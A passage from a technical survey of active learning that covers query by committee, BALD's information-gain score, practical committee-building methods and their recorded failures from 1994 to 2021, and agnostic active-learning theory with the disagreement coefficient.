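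Sollich's self-confirming hypotheses, three years later, are the same kind of failure in a learner that classifies.

Comparing several models can help. A learner that allowed for a parabola would, under D-optimality, take a third of its measurements in the middle of the interval, and would soon detect the curve. MacKay's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian methods for adaptive models* (1992), develops a way of comparing models by how probable they make the data, and reports that checking its conclusions against cross-validation helps to detect poor assumptions. Cross-validation holds back some of the training data and measures the model's error on it. But Cohn and colleagues note that this assumes the training data represent the natural distribution of inputs, which may be false when the learner chose the data. In the example, holding back some of the measurements taken at the two ends would not show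 that the line is wrong.

### Minimising the variance of predictions

Cohn and colleagues did not try to maximise information about parameters. They wanted the smallest possible error on future inputs, and started from the standard way of dividing up a learner's expected squared error:

$$\text{error}=\text{noise}+\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

No choice of data can reduce the noise. The bias is the error that would remain on average over many training sets, as when a straight line has to fit a curve. The variance measures how much the prediction would change from one training set to another. They assumed that the bias was negligible and chose queries to reduce the variance.

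For each candidate query, the program estimates the distribution of possible answers and uses it to calculate the expected variance of its predictions after the query, averaged over reference points drawn from the natural distribution of inputs. It then chooses the query with the lowest average variance. A G-optimal design instead minimizes the largest variance at any point.

Cohn and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm with two joints. The learner had to predict the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles, and chose each query from 64 random candidates, using 64 reference points. One of their two learners modelled the data as a mixture of 60 Gaussians. With chosen queries, its mean squared error was consistently about a third of its error with random queries. The other learner fitted a local straight line around each point, and it also did significantly better with chosen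 queries. With 100 training points, it took about 0.3 seconds to choose a query on a workstation of the time. That is a short delay if a measurement costs thousands of dollars, as they say it can in industry.

Cohn and colleagues' method took account of the distribution of future inputs, which information about parameters leaves out, but it did not address MacKay's warning. For the straight line, measuring only at the two ends also minimises the average variance, so a learner following this rule would miss the curve too. They acknowledged that ignoring bias could lead to significant errors, and called reducing it the most important direction for future work.

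By 2005 these ideas had appeared in many fields. Paninski, who started from the problem of choosing experiments to maximise mutual information, described a "wide and somewhat scattered literature" and listed work from statistics and computer vision alongside the papers by MacKay, Cohn and colleagues, and Freund and colleagues.

### From parameters to predictions

Lindley's formula is hard to use directly for complicated models. It requires the entropy of a distribution over all the parameters and a new posterior for each possible answer to each candidate query. Ranking 10,000 pairs of texts with two possible answers each would take 20,000 posterior updates.

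Houlsby and colleagues avoided both problems with a short piece of algebra. The joint entropy of the parameters and the answer is the same whichever one comes first:

$$H[\theta]+\mathbb{E}_\theta H[y\mid x,\theta]\;=\;H[\theta,y\mid x]\;=\;H[y\mid x]+\mathbb{E}_y H[\theta\mid y,x].$$

Moving two terms across gives

$$\underbrace{H[\theta]-\mathbb{E}_y H[\theta\mid y,x]}_{\text{information gain}}\;=\;H[y\mid x]-\mathbb{E}_\theta H[y\mid x,\theta].$$

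The left side is Lindley's measure. The right side contains only entropies of the answer, so one posterior is enough to score every candidate. For a yes-or-no answer, each entropy depends on a single probability.

In the example of the person who may like short answers, the learner gives the short answer a probability of 0.82, and the entropy of that prediction is 0.68 bit. If the learner knew the person's taste, the prediction would be 0.9 or 0.1, with an entropy of 0.47 bit either way. The difference is 0.21 bit, the same as before.

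The first term on the right, $H[y\mid x]$, is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second, $\mathbb{E}_\theta H[y\mid x,\theta]$, is the aleatoric part, which would remain if the learner knew the parameters. The difference is the epistemic part. The score is high when the different parameter settings give confident but conflicting predictions. Houlsby and colleagues called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

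### The same score for a committee

With $K$ committee members standing in for the posterior, the score is simple to compute. If member $k$ predicts a yes with probability $p_k$, and $\bar p$ is the average of the predictions, the information gain is

$$H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),$$

the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions.

This can also be written as an average distance. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. From a member to the committee's average, it is

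$$\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,\bar p)=p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{\bar p}+(1-p_k)\log_2\frac{1-p_k}{1-\bar p}.$$

Split each logarithm into a difference and average over the members. The terms with $\log_2 p_k$ and $\log_2(1-p_k)$ add up to minus the average entropy of the members. In the remaining terms, $\bar p$ is the same for everyone, so averaging turns $p_k$ into $\bar p$ and leaves $H(\bar p)$. Therefore

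$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,\bar p)=H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k).$$

*Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification* (McCallum and Nigam, 1998) used this score with a committee 13 years before BALD. It ranked documents by the average KL divergence of each committee member's prediction from the mean prediction. The method needed less than two-thirds as many labels as earlier QBC methods, but it also favoured documents that resembled many others in the pool, so the score may not explain all of the improvement.

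Houlsby and colleagues do not cite the 1998 paper. They recognise that BALD with a sampled posterior is query by committee "with a probabilistic measure of disagreement", but the version of QBC in their experiments counts votes, a weaker method than the one available since 1998.

### Three measures of disagreement

Two other scores are common. Vote entropy turns each prediction into a vote and computes the entropy of the vote shares. If $v$ is the fraction of members that predict a yes with probability above one half, it equals $H(v)$. The variance of the predictions is

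$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2.$$

When the members are always certain, as in the 1992 version of QBC, vote entropy and information gain are identical, because every $H(p_k)$ is zero. With noisy answers, the two measures can rank queries in opposite orders. The table compares three committees of two members, with entropies and information gain in bits.

| Committee | Predictions | Vote entropy | Variance | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
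|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 and 0.40 | 1 | 0.0100 | 1 | 0.029 |
| B | 0.99 and 0.81 | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.469 | 0.078 |
| C | 0.50 and 0.50 | depends on how ties break | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Committee A has higher vote entropy and higher variance, but labeling B's query gives more than two and a half times as much information.

To see why, suppose each member is equally likely to be right. In A, a yes changes the odds to 60:40 in favour of the first member, and a no changes them to 60:40 in favour of the second, so either answer is weak evidence. In B, a yes is likely but changes the odds only to 55:45 in favour of the first member. A no has a probability of just 0.1, but it is 19 times as likely if the second member is right, so it would change the odds to 95:5 in that member's favour.

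For small disagreements, the information gain is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\cdot\frac{\text{variance of the predictions}}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

The denominator is the noise, the variance of the answer itself, so this is the same ratio of $s^2$ to $\sigma^2$ as in the straight-line problem. The noise there was constant, so $s^2$ alone gave the right ranking. For a yes-or-no answer, the noise is largest at fifty-fifty and shrinks towards either end, so the same difference between predictions gives a larger ratio at 0.9 than at 0.5. The Bradley-Terry formula also shows this, since A's members disagree by 0.8 about the difference in reward between the two options, and B's disagree by 3.1.

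Both members of committee C give the two answers equal probability, as in the choice between the gold and silver necklaces. Their average prediction has the maximum entropy of one bit, the same as A's and more than twice B's. A learner that ranked queries by total uncertainty would put C's query level with A's and well ahead of B's, although neither member of C would learn anything from the label. Vote entropy is nearly as bad here. If the two predictions were 0.51 and 0.49, the vote entropy would be one bit, but the information gain would be only 0.0003 bit.

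Information gain is not always the right score. Both members of B expect the same winner, so the label is of little use to someone who only needs to know which option usually wins. B's advantage also depends on taking the members' confident predictions literally. If one answer in ten is a random click, the predictions in B should be 0.941 and 0.779, and the gain falls by almost half, to 0.042 bit. In A it falls by only a fifth, to 0.023 bit. A committee that did not account for these clicks would overrate queries like B's and could give too much weight to a careless no. MacKay's warning applies here too, because the committee's model of the noise would be wrong.

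### Preferences with Gaussian processes

Houlsby and colleagues used a Gaussian process for BALD instead of a committee. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A formula called the kernel specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. The probability of a yes is $\Phi(f(x))$, where $f$ is the unknown function and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one.

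Once the learner has an approximate posterior with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ for $f(x)$, the information gain is very nearly

$$H\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)\right)-\frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+C^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma^2+C^2)}\right),\qquad C=\sqrt{\frac{\pi\ln 2}{2}}.$$

If $\mu=0$, the predicted probability is one half regardless of the variance. The formula then gives 0 bits when $\sigma=0$, as with the necklaces, and 0.67 bits when $\sigma=3$, as may be the case with the two topology proofs.

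To apply this to comparisons, they took the model that Chu and Ghahramani had proposed in 2005, in which each item $u$ has an unknown value $f(u)$ and a person compares two values with some Gaussian noise added. The difference $g(u,v)=f(u)-f(v)$ is also a Gaussian process. If $k$ is the kernel for single items, the kernel for pairs is

$$k_{\text{pref}}\big((u,v),(u',v')\big)=k(u,u')+k(v,v')-k(u,v')-k(v,u').$$

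Swapping the items in a pair reverses the sign of $g$, so the probabilities of preferring $u$ to $v$ and $v$ to $u$ add up to one. The variance of $g(u,v)$ is $k(u,u)+k(v,v)-2k(u,v)$, which is close to zero when the two items are nearly identical. The learner therefore needs no separate rule to avoid asking people to choose between near-copies.

The quality of the posterior mattered much more than the approximations in the formula. On a cancer dataset, Houlsby and colleagues measured how much of the best available information gain a learner lost by using approximate scores. With a posterior from extensive sampling, the loss was only 0.16%. With expectation propagation, a standard method of fitting a Gaussian to the posterior, it was about 7%. With Laplace's method, which fits the Gaussian at the posterior's peak, it was about 40%. This was one dataset and one kind of model, but it suggests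 that a correct formula for disagreement helps little if the models being compared are a poor sample of the posterior.

Houlsby and colleagues then compared BALD with eight other ways of choosing labels. One artificial dataset had a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes. QBC with votes did poorly on it, and so did total entropy, which uses only the entropy of the average prediction, as the example of committee C would suggest. Going from two committee members to 100 did not fix this for QBC, because counting votes discards how confident each member is. The differences were smaller on the real classification datasets. BALD needed the fewest labels on average, but QBC often came close. Total entropy did just as well on many datasets, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise.

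BALD also beat random selection at learning preferences. On one of the three preference tasks it did badly for the first few queries, possibly because the kernel's settings were fixed in advance, and the paper suggests choosing the first few points at random. The tasks were converted from standard regression datasets, one of them about computer processor performance. The item with the higher recorded value won each comparison, so the preferences did not come from people. BALD's advantage over simpler scores should be largest when answers are noisy, so these experiments did not test the case that matters most for human judgements.

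## Committees in practice and their recorded failures, 1994 to 2021

Scoring a committee's disagreement is easy, but building the committee is harder because nobody can sample hypotheses exactly from the posterior of most useful models. From the mid-1990s, practitioners tried easier ways to build one, and many of their committees saved a lot of labeling. The committees also failed in recurring ways, most of which had been documented before alignment researchers took up the idea in 2017.

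### Drawing a committee from counts

*Committee-Based Sampling for Training Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dagan and Engelson, 1995) drew committee members at random from a distribution that depended on the labels collected so far. *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999) tested the method on part-of-speech tagging, the task of labeling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech.

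Their tagger used two sets of probabilities, both estimated by counting: how often each word has each tag, and how often one tag follows another. A model like this has no useful version space, because almost any probabilities could have produced the labels. It does have a posterior, which they approximated one parameter at a time. If something has happened in a fraction $\hat p$ of $N$ cases, each committee member gets its own value for the probability, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\hat p$ and variance

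$$\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}.$$

They illustrate this with a machine that flips coins of many colours. The learner pays to see each result and has to predict heads or tails for each colour. Suppose red coins have landed heads 60% of the time. After 10 flips, two members drawn this way have an almost 40% chance of making different predictions. The chance falls to 4% after 100 flips and practically zero after 1,000. Red coins are still just as random, but more flips would not change the prediction, so the learner stops querying them.

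For the real task, the tagger started with 1,000 tagged words and the committee chose further examples from a corpus of a million words. The baseline, which tagged every sentence in random order, needed 98,000 ambiguous words to reach 92.6% accuracy on such words. The committees needed 18,000 to 25,000. They also disagreed more on words that the tagger got wrong, where vote entropy averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for words it got right.

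A committee of two, with no settings to adjust, did about as well as committees of five. For the larger committees, Argamon-Engelson and Dagan multiplied the variance by 50 and picked the best settings by hand. Picking settings this way requires labels that a real project doesn't have yet, so the result for two members is more useful.

### Resampling the data

Most models don't have a posterior that simple. In 1998 Abe and Mamitsuka avoided the need for one by varying the training data. In query by bagging, each member trains on a random sample of the labelled examples, drawn with replacement and as large as the original set. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the examples, so the members differ. In query by boosting, members train one after another, and each gives more weight to the examples that earlier members got wrong. In both methods, the next query is the example on which the vote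 is closest.

Olsson (2009), in *A literature survey of active machine learning*, reports that Abe and Mamitsuka tested both methods with decision trees on eight standard datasets, and that both significantly outperformed a single tree and ordinary boosted trees.

Bagging works with any learning algorithm, but resampling can only vary what the labelled data already contain. If every label so far is positive, every resample is also entirely positive, and the members will agree about everything. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan mention another simple method, from a 1995 report by Matan, which trains several neural networks from different initial weights. Both methods were later used in committees of reward models.

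### Sampling in fewer dimensions

Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby (2005), in *Query By Committee Made Real*, stayed much closer to the original algorithm by drawing linear classifiers at random from the version space. The large number of dimensions made this sampling difficult. One of their tasks was to tell male from female faces in images of 5,100 pixels, for which a plain linear classifier has 5,100 weights.

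"Query by Committee Made Real" (2005) uses the fact that the committee only has to fit the examples labelled so far and make a prediction for one new candidate. With $k$ labels, the labelled examples and the candidate together span at most $k+1$ dimensions, and the part of a classifier outside that space doesn't affect its predictions for them. The paper proves that, under a uniform prior, the sampler can work entirely inside the smaller space without changing the probability that two members disagree about the candidate. After 100 labels, it works in at most 101 dimensions. Because the sampler uses only inner products between examples, it also works with kernels, which let a linear method fit curved boundaries.

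Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues drew hypotheses using a random walk called hit and run. At each step, the walk picks a line in a random direction through its current point in the version space, then jumps to a random point on the part of the line inside that space. The known proofs require a number of steps that grows as the cube of the dimension, with very large constants. Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues took between a few hundred and a few thousand steps, so their draws were only approximately random.

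On an artificial problem with 15 dimensions, the committee's error after 120 labels was about 0.7%, compared with 6% for a support vector machine (SVM, a standard classifier) trained on random examples. The error fell exponentially, as Freund and colleagues' theorem predicts. In 45 dimensions, it halved about every 67 labels, according to the fitted curve. On the faces, the committee's error with 140 labels averaged 3.6 percentage points lower than the SVM's over 20 trials.

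The random baseline used a different classifier, an SVM, so these gaps reflect both the choice of examples and the choice of classifier. An SVM trained on the faces the committee had chosen did better than the SVM trained on random faces but worse than the committee's own classifier, so the choice of examples accounted for only part of the gain.

Like the original algorithm, the method assumes that every label is correct.

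### Why the members must differ

Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave an exact account of what disagreement is worth when models predict numbers. Suppose member $k$ predicts $V_k$ and has weight $w_k$, with the weights adding up to one. The ensemble predicts the weighted average $\bar V$, and the correct value is $f$. Then

$$\underbrace{(f-\bar V)^2}_{\text{ensemble error}}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(f-V_k)^2}_{\text{average error}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(V_k-\bar V)^2}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

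This follows from writing $f-V_k$ as $(f-\bar V)-(V_k-\bar V)$, squaring it and taking the weighted average over the members. The cross term vanishes because the weighted deviations from a weighted average add up to zero. That leaves the sum of the ensemble error and the ambiguity, Krogh and Vedelsby's name for the disagreement.

Suppose two members predict 3 and 7 and the correct value is 6. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. The ensemble predicts 5, so its squared error is 1. The difference of 4 is the ambiguity. Identical members have no ambiguity, so averaging them doesn't reduce the error.

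Ambiguity can be computed without labels, and the average error is never smaller than the ambiguity. Where ambiguity is high, the members' average error must therefore also be high. But the average error can be high even where ambiguity is low, because a mistake that all the members share does not make them disagree. If the correct value in the example were 10, the ambiguity would still be 4, but the average error would be 29. If every reward model in a committee overrates long answers by the same amount, comparing their scores will not reveal it.

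Krogh and Vedelsby tested active learning with five small networks that had to learn a square wave. Each query was the input, out of 800 random candidates, on which the networks disagreed most. The ensemble learned significantly better than it did with randomly chosen queries, and its results varied less between runs.

But under the formula, more disagreement lowers the ensemble's error only if the networks' average error does not rise by as much. When Krogh and Vedelsby held back a different 40 of 200 training examples from each network, the networks disagreed more, but each had less to learn from. The ensemble's error was the same as with no examples held back. In other set-ups, holding back examples raised the error in some cases and lowered it in others.

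*Diverse Ensembles for Active Learning* (Melville and Mooney, 2004) used an algorithm called Decorate to force committee members to differ. Decorate trains each new decision tree partly on artificial examples whose labels tend to contradict the current ensemble, and rejects the tree if adding it increases the error on the real training data. On at least 13 of 15 datasets, the resulting trees disagreed with their ensemble significantly more often than bagged trees did. Choosing examples with Decorate ensembles reduced the labels needed to reach a target error by 22% on average, compared with training the same kind of ensemble on random examples.

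A committee can be useful even if its members aren't sampled from the posterior. Their disagreement then depends partly on how strongly the algorithm encourages them to differ, so it can't be interpreted as a probability.

### Outliers

A committee is likely to disagree about a document unlike any other, because no label collected so far bears on it. Its own label is therefore of little use for classifying the others. Roy and McCallum (2001), in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, attribute committees' choice of outliers to effort spent ruling out parameter values that don't affect the error rate. The learner in Freund and colleagues' two-threshold game has the same problem when it only maximises information. The last six face images that Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues' committee asked about were all either overexposed or partly covered by scarves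 and sunglasses.

Filtering a natural stream should give some protection from odd examples, but it may not be enough for text. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan report that McCallum and Nigam found a stream-based committee scored by vote entropy did worse than labelling every document in order. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan guessed that each kind of odd document is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they take up many of the queries.

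McCallum and Nigam proposed multiplying the committee's disagreement about a document by the document's density, a measure of how much it resembles the rest of the pool. The density is $e^{-\beta\bar D}$, where $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence between the other documents' word frequencies and a smoothed version of the document's own. Nigam (2001) tested this in *Using Unlabeled Data to Improve Text Classification*, with a committee of three and nearly 5,000 posts from five computing newsgroups. The table shows how many labelled posts each method needed to classify 51% of test posts correctly, compared with about 20% for guessing.

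| Method | Labelled posts needed |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 59 |
| Committee, posts in a stream | 51 |
| Committee, highest disagreement in the pool | 40 |
| Committee, disagreement times density | 30 |

Density weighting roughly halved the number of labels needed. It may have reduced labelling time by less than half, because it favoured long posts, and the first ones it picked were usually lists of frequently asked questions.

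Roy and McCallum thought density too rough a guide. They estimated the benefit of labeling each candidate directly, by retraining the classifier with each of its possible labels and measuring how much uncertainty would remain across the pool. On one pair of newsgroups, this method reached 77% accuracy after 16 queries, while the density-weighted committee needed 68. On a harder pair, it needed 42 queries and the committee needed 70. Retraining their classifier meant updating only a few word counts, so choosing a query usually took less than a second. Retraining a large neural network for every candidate would cost far more than the labels.

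### Noisy items

Vote entropy overrates questions with no predictable answer, and collecting more labels does not fix this. Suppose the green coins in the coin machine are exactly fair. Under Argamon-Engelson and Dagan's approximation, two members disagree about a green coin a third of the time on average, whether the learner has seen 100 flips or a million, even though the members' estimates get closer together with more flips.

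Scoring by information gain avoids this, but it does not always improve accuracy. When Melville and Mooney ranked examples by information gain, they needed 83% as many labels as random choice on average, compared with 78% when they ranked by how close the averaged prediction was to a tie. They suggest that information gain also improves the predicted probabilities, which accuracy does not measure. A reward model also needs accurate probabilities, so the result may not carry over.

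### Redundant batches

Retraining after every answer is slow, and annotators usually work on many items at once. The simplest way to build a batch is to take the candidates with the highest scores, but those may all be nearly the same question.

Suppose a learner in the hidden-threshold game has to choose ten questions in advance. If it picks the ten with the highest scores, they will all lie close to the midpoint and together yield little more than one bit. Ten evenly spaced questions yield $\log_2 11$, or about 3.5 bits, compared with ten bits for questions asked one at a time, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval.

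Argamon-Engelson and Dagan saw no such loss when they picked the best five examples from batches of between 50 and 1,000. They picked few examples at a time, and the same sentence rarely occurs twice. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) tested a harder case in *BatchBALD*. BALD did worse than random choice when it chose ten images at a time from a set of handwritten digits containing three slightly noisy copies of each image.

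They fixed this by scoring each batch by how much information all its answers together would give about the model, so a near-copy of an image already in the batch adds almost nothing to the score. On the same data, this method beat both BALD and random choice. Computing the exact score requires a sum over every combination of answers. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations, but ten images of digits have ten billion, so larger batches need approximations.

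### Poor starts on rare classes

If one example in 1,000 belongs to the class of interest, a random starting set of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none. Every committee member may then predict the common class everywhere, which leaves no disagreement to guide the choice of examples to label next. Many experiments avoid this problem by starting with examples of every class. Nigam started with one labelled post from each newsgroup, and Roy and McCallum started with three.

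Attenberg and Provost (2010), in *Why Label When You Can Search?*, studied active learning with rare classes in online advertising, where brands want to keep their adverts away from objectionable pages. Such pages are too rare for ordinary sampling to find enough of them. Attenberg and Provost proposed paying people to search for examples of each class. When the class imbalance was extreme, even basic versions of this did far better than active learning. Finding an example can cost more than labelling one, so the best choice depends on the two costs. In intermediate cases, combining search and active learning worked well.

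Once the labelled set includes some rare examples, class imbalance can favour active learning. Nigam notes that choosing examples at random then does very badly, because nearly every label goes to the common class. McCallum and Nigam found much larger savings in labelling on news articles with rare topics than on the evenly divided newsgroups. A reported saving on a rare class therefore depends heavily on which examples the experimenter put in the starting set.

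### Data that suit the model that chose them

People often keep labelled data for longer than the model that chose it, so the data may later train a different one. Melville and Mooney tested how much the choice of committee matters by having different committees choose examples for the same Decorate ensemble. On a dataset of soybean diseases, examples chosen by Decorate's own committee reduced the ensemble's error by 27% compared with random examples, while those chosen by bagging reduced it by 19% and those chosen by boosting by 17%. On another dataset, Decorate's choices reduced the error by about 2%, while the other committees' choices increased it slightly. Melville and Mooney ran this test on only four datasets, all picked because Decorate had already done well on them.

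In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2019), Lowell, Lipton and Wallace trained a new kind of model for language tasks on data that an older kind had chosen. It did not consistently beat the same model trained on randomly chosen data.

Choosing examples with the same model that will train on them avoids the problem only until someone replaces that model. Labelling some random examples too would limit the damage, but it reduces the number of labels saved. This matters for anyone who collects human comparisons with one language model and hopes to reuse them for the next.

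### Ties with random choice

Choosing examples by committee often works no better than choosing them at random, and the reason is not always clear. In Melville and Mooney's main experiment, query by bagging needed more labels than a Decorate ensemble trained on random examples on 7 of 15 datasets, and on one more it never reached the target error. Query by boosting needed more labels on 8 datasets and missed the target on 2. Decorate is a strong ensemble for small datasets, so part of the gap comes from the models rather than the choice of examples. Roy and McCallum used the same classifier throughout their comparison, and on job descriptions their density-weighted committee and random choice both needed 36 documents to reach 82% accuracy.

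Schein and Ungar (2007), in *Active Learning for Logistic Regression*, compared several methods on logistic regression, the form the Bradley-Terry model takes when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Query by committee and uncertainty sampling gave mixed results, many of them negative. Methods from experimental design that minimise the variance of predictions were the most likely to match or beat random choice, but they were so slow that running time limited the experiments.

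*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) reports a more specific cause. Across five models and four datasets of questions about images, a wide range of active learning methods failed to beat random choice. The methods kept selecting groups of questions that the models could not learn, such as those that require reading text in the image or knowing outside facts. Active learning improved significantly when Karamcheti and colleagues removed such questions from the pool, but doing so requires someone to identify them first. Density weighting would probably not help, because these questions come in large groups and resemble one another.

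In a 2009 questionnaire that Olsson helped to run, only 20% of respondents had ever used active learning to speed up the labelling of language data. Inconsistent results are a good reason for caution, because a project can only find out whether a committee beats random choice by labelling data chosen each way, which requires the extra labelling it was trying to avoid.

### The failures and their remedies

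1. Members that are too similar miss the mistakes they share. Forcing them to differ saved about a fifth of the labels in Melville and Mooney's tests, but the disagreement no longer measures probability.
2. Outliers attract queries. Density weighting helped on newsgroups and only tied with random choice on job descriptions.
3. Noisy items attract queries. Information gain discounts noise that the models represent correctly.
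4. Batches contain near-copies. Scoring the whole batch works, at a computational cost that grows quickly with its size.
5. A starting set without rare cases gives the committee nothing to disagree about. Paying people to search for such cases works if they know what to look for.
6. The chosen data may not suit a later model. Adding random examples limits the risk and reduces the saving.
7. The committee may only tie with random choice. Variance-based designs were more reliable for logistic regression, but slow.

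## Theory for noisy labels and wrong models, 2005 to 2014

Freund and colleagues' 1997 theorem did not cover wrong labels or models that cannot fit the data exactly. Theorists studied both cases in the mid-2000s. They also found that the exponential reduction in labels needed can disappear even when every label is correct.

### Hard problems without noise

Suppose examples lie along a line and the positive ones fill a single interval. Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, divides the line into pieces that each hold a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples, and lets the positive interval be any one of them. A query reveals only whether one piece is the positive one. With 100 pieces, a learner has to try about 50 for an even chance of finding it, and with 1,000 pieces about 500. The number of labels grows like $1/\varepsilon$, as it does with random examples.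 Finding a single threshold to the same precision takes only 7 queries with 100 pieces and 10 with 1,000.

This does not contradict the 1997 theorem, because the information gain has no fixed minimum here. A query with a 1 in 100 chance of a positive answer gains 0.08 bit, and the gain shrinks as that chance falls. Straight lines that separate points on a circle have the same problem, unless they must pass through the centre. A line that misses the centre can cut off a tiny slice, which the learner has to find.

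The number of labels needed depends heavily on the target. If the positive interval holds 20% of the examples, finding a positive one takes about five random labels, and bisection can then locate both ends to within 0.001 with about 20 more. If the interval holds only 0.1%, finding the first positive takes about 1,000 labels. Attenberg and Provost ran into the same difficulty with rare classes.

Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman (2008) warn against reading too much into such lower bounds. They prove that active learning often gives exponential savings in the limit on problems where theorists had thought it useless. For any particular interval, the number of labels needed to find the first positive example does not depend on $\varepsilon$, and the number needed after that grows only logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$. A project that uses all its labels to find the first positive example would not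 benefit from these savings.

Extra unlabelled examples can sometimes reduce the number of labels a learner needs. In another of Dasgupta's examples, a tiny fraction of the data comes from a second circle, which even the awkward lines cut in half. By bisecting on that circle, the learner finds out where to look on the first one, so the number of labels is logarithmic again. But if one example in a million comes from the second circle, the learner may have to look through a million examples to find it.

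### When no hypothesis is exactly right

Agnostic active learning makes no assumption about why labels and hypotheses disagree. The oracle may make mistakes, the labels may be random, or the model may be too simple. The goal is to find a hypothesis whose error rate is at most $\eta+\varepsilon$, where $\eta$ is the error rate of the best hypothesis available.

*Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) introduced $A^2$, the first algorithm with a guarantee in this setting. The guarantee requires only that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. With noisy labels or a wrong model, one wrong prediction no longer rules out a hypothesis. Even a hypothesis that does badly on all the queries so far may be the best one overall, because the queries are an unrepresentative sample.

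$A^2$ keeps a set of surviving hypotheses and works in rounds:

1. Find the region of uncertainty, where at least two survivors disagree.
2. Draw random examples from that region and ask for their labels.
3. For each survivor, compute a lower and an upper bound on its error rate within the region. The bounds must hold for all survivors at once with high probability.
4. Remove every hypothesis whose lower bound is above the smallest upper bound.
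5. If the region has not yet shrunk by half, label a larger sample and repeat steps 3 and 4. If it has, start a new round in the smaller region.

The surviving hypotheses make the same predictions outside the region, and therefore the same mistakes, so the learner can compare them using only labels from inside it. The best hypothesis survives as long as the bounds hold. The algorithm stops once the remaining uncertainty about error rates, multiplied by the region's share of the examples, is at most $\varepsilon$. For example, if the region holds 4% of the examples, knowing the best error rate inside it to within 25 percentage points gives an overall precision of one percentage point.

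For a single threshold, the number of rounds is at most about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, but the number of labels needed per round depends on the noise. Suppose the best threshold gets 1% of examples wrong, all of them close to the threshold. Its error rate within the region is 1% at first, 8% when the region has shrunk to 1/8 of the examples, and 32% when it has shrunk to 1/32. The algorithm therefore has to find the best threshold from noisier labels in each round.

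Balcan and colleagues prove that if $\eta$ is below $\varepsilon/16$, the number of labels still grows only logarithmically, up to small factors. If $\eta$ is above $\varepsilon$, the region no longer shrinks reliably once its size is proportional to $\eta$, and the algorithm needs on the order of $\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels. In the worst case, it needs about twice as many labels as a standard method that labels random examples and uses the same kind of bounds.

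The guarantee is hard to use. The algorithm has to check every hypothesis, which is impossible for most models, and the bounds on error are often so loose that the algorithm uses many more labels than it needs.

### The disagreement coefficient

Hanneke (2007), in *A Bound on the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning*, gave the first general bound for $A^2$. The bound uses a number called the disagreement coefficient, which measures how fast the region of uncertainty shrinks as the surviving hypotheses improve.

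Let $h^*$ be the best hypothesis, and let $B(h^*,r)$ contain every hypothesis that disagrees with it on at most a fraction $r$ of examples. Let $\mathrm{DIS}$ be the set of inputs on which at least two members of this ball disagree. The coefficient is

$$\theta=\sup_{r>0}\frac{P\big[\mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*,r))\big]}{r}.$$

If examples are uniform between 0 and 1, the thresholds that disagree with a threshold at 0.5 on at most 5% of examples lie between 0.45 and 0.55. They disagree among themselves only about inputs in that range, which holds 10% of the examples. The ratio of 10% to 5% is 2, and it stays 2 for every smaller disagreement limit $r$, so $\theta=2$. Without noise, once every surviving threshold has an error below 1%, the learner asks for labels on at most 2% of new examples.

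For an interval that holds 1% of the examples, $\theta$ is at least 100, because the ball with $r$ slightly above 0.01 includes tiny intervals anywhere on the line. For any input, some members of the ball therefore disagree. Dasgupta's survey *Two faces of active learning* gives a value of at most $\sqrt d$ for perceptrons with examples spread uniformly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. That is 64 for 4,096 dimensions, far smaller than the exponential factor in the 1997 bound.

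With VC dimension $d$ and no noise, the number of labels is at most about $\theta d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With noise, an algorithm by Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni needs at most about

$$\theta\left(d\log^2\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{d\eta^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

These bounds apply to learners that query any example on which any two remaining hypotheses disagree. Dasgupta calls such learners mellow, and places QBC among the aggressive ones, which look for highly informative queries. When the survey appeared, theorists knew how to make only mellow learners work on data that no hypothesis fits. So the new theory of noisy data did not cover the committees people were using.

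Mellow learners can be slow to show a benefit. Dasgupta tested one on two overlapping clouds of points in ten dimensions, where the best linear classifier has an error of 5%. With 50 labels, the learner reached an error that would take about 500 labels on randomly chosen points. But it had no advantage until the error was down to about 8%, so choosing queries helped only with the last three percentage points. The test also used an ideal bound that depends on the best hypothesis, which a real learner cannot know.

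### What noise costs

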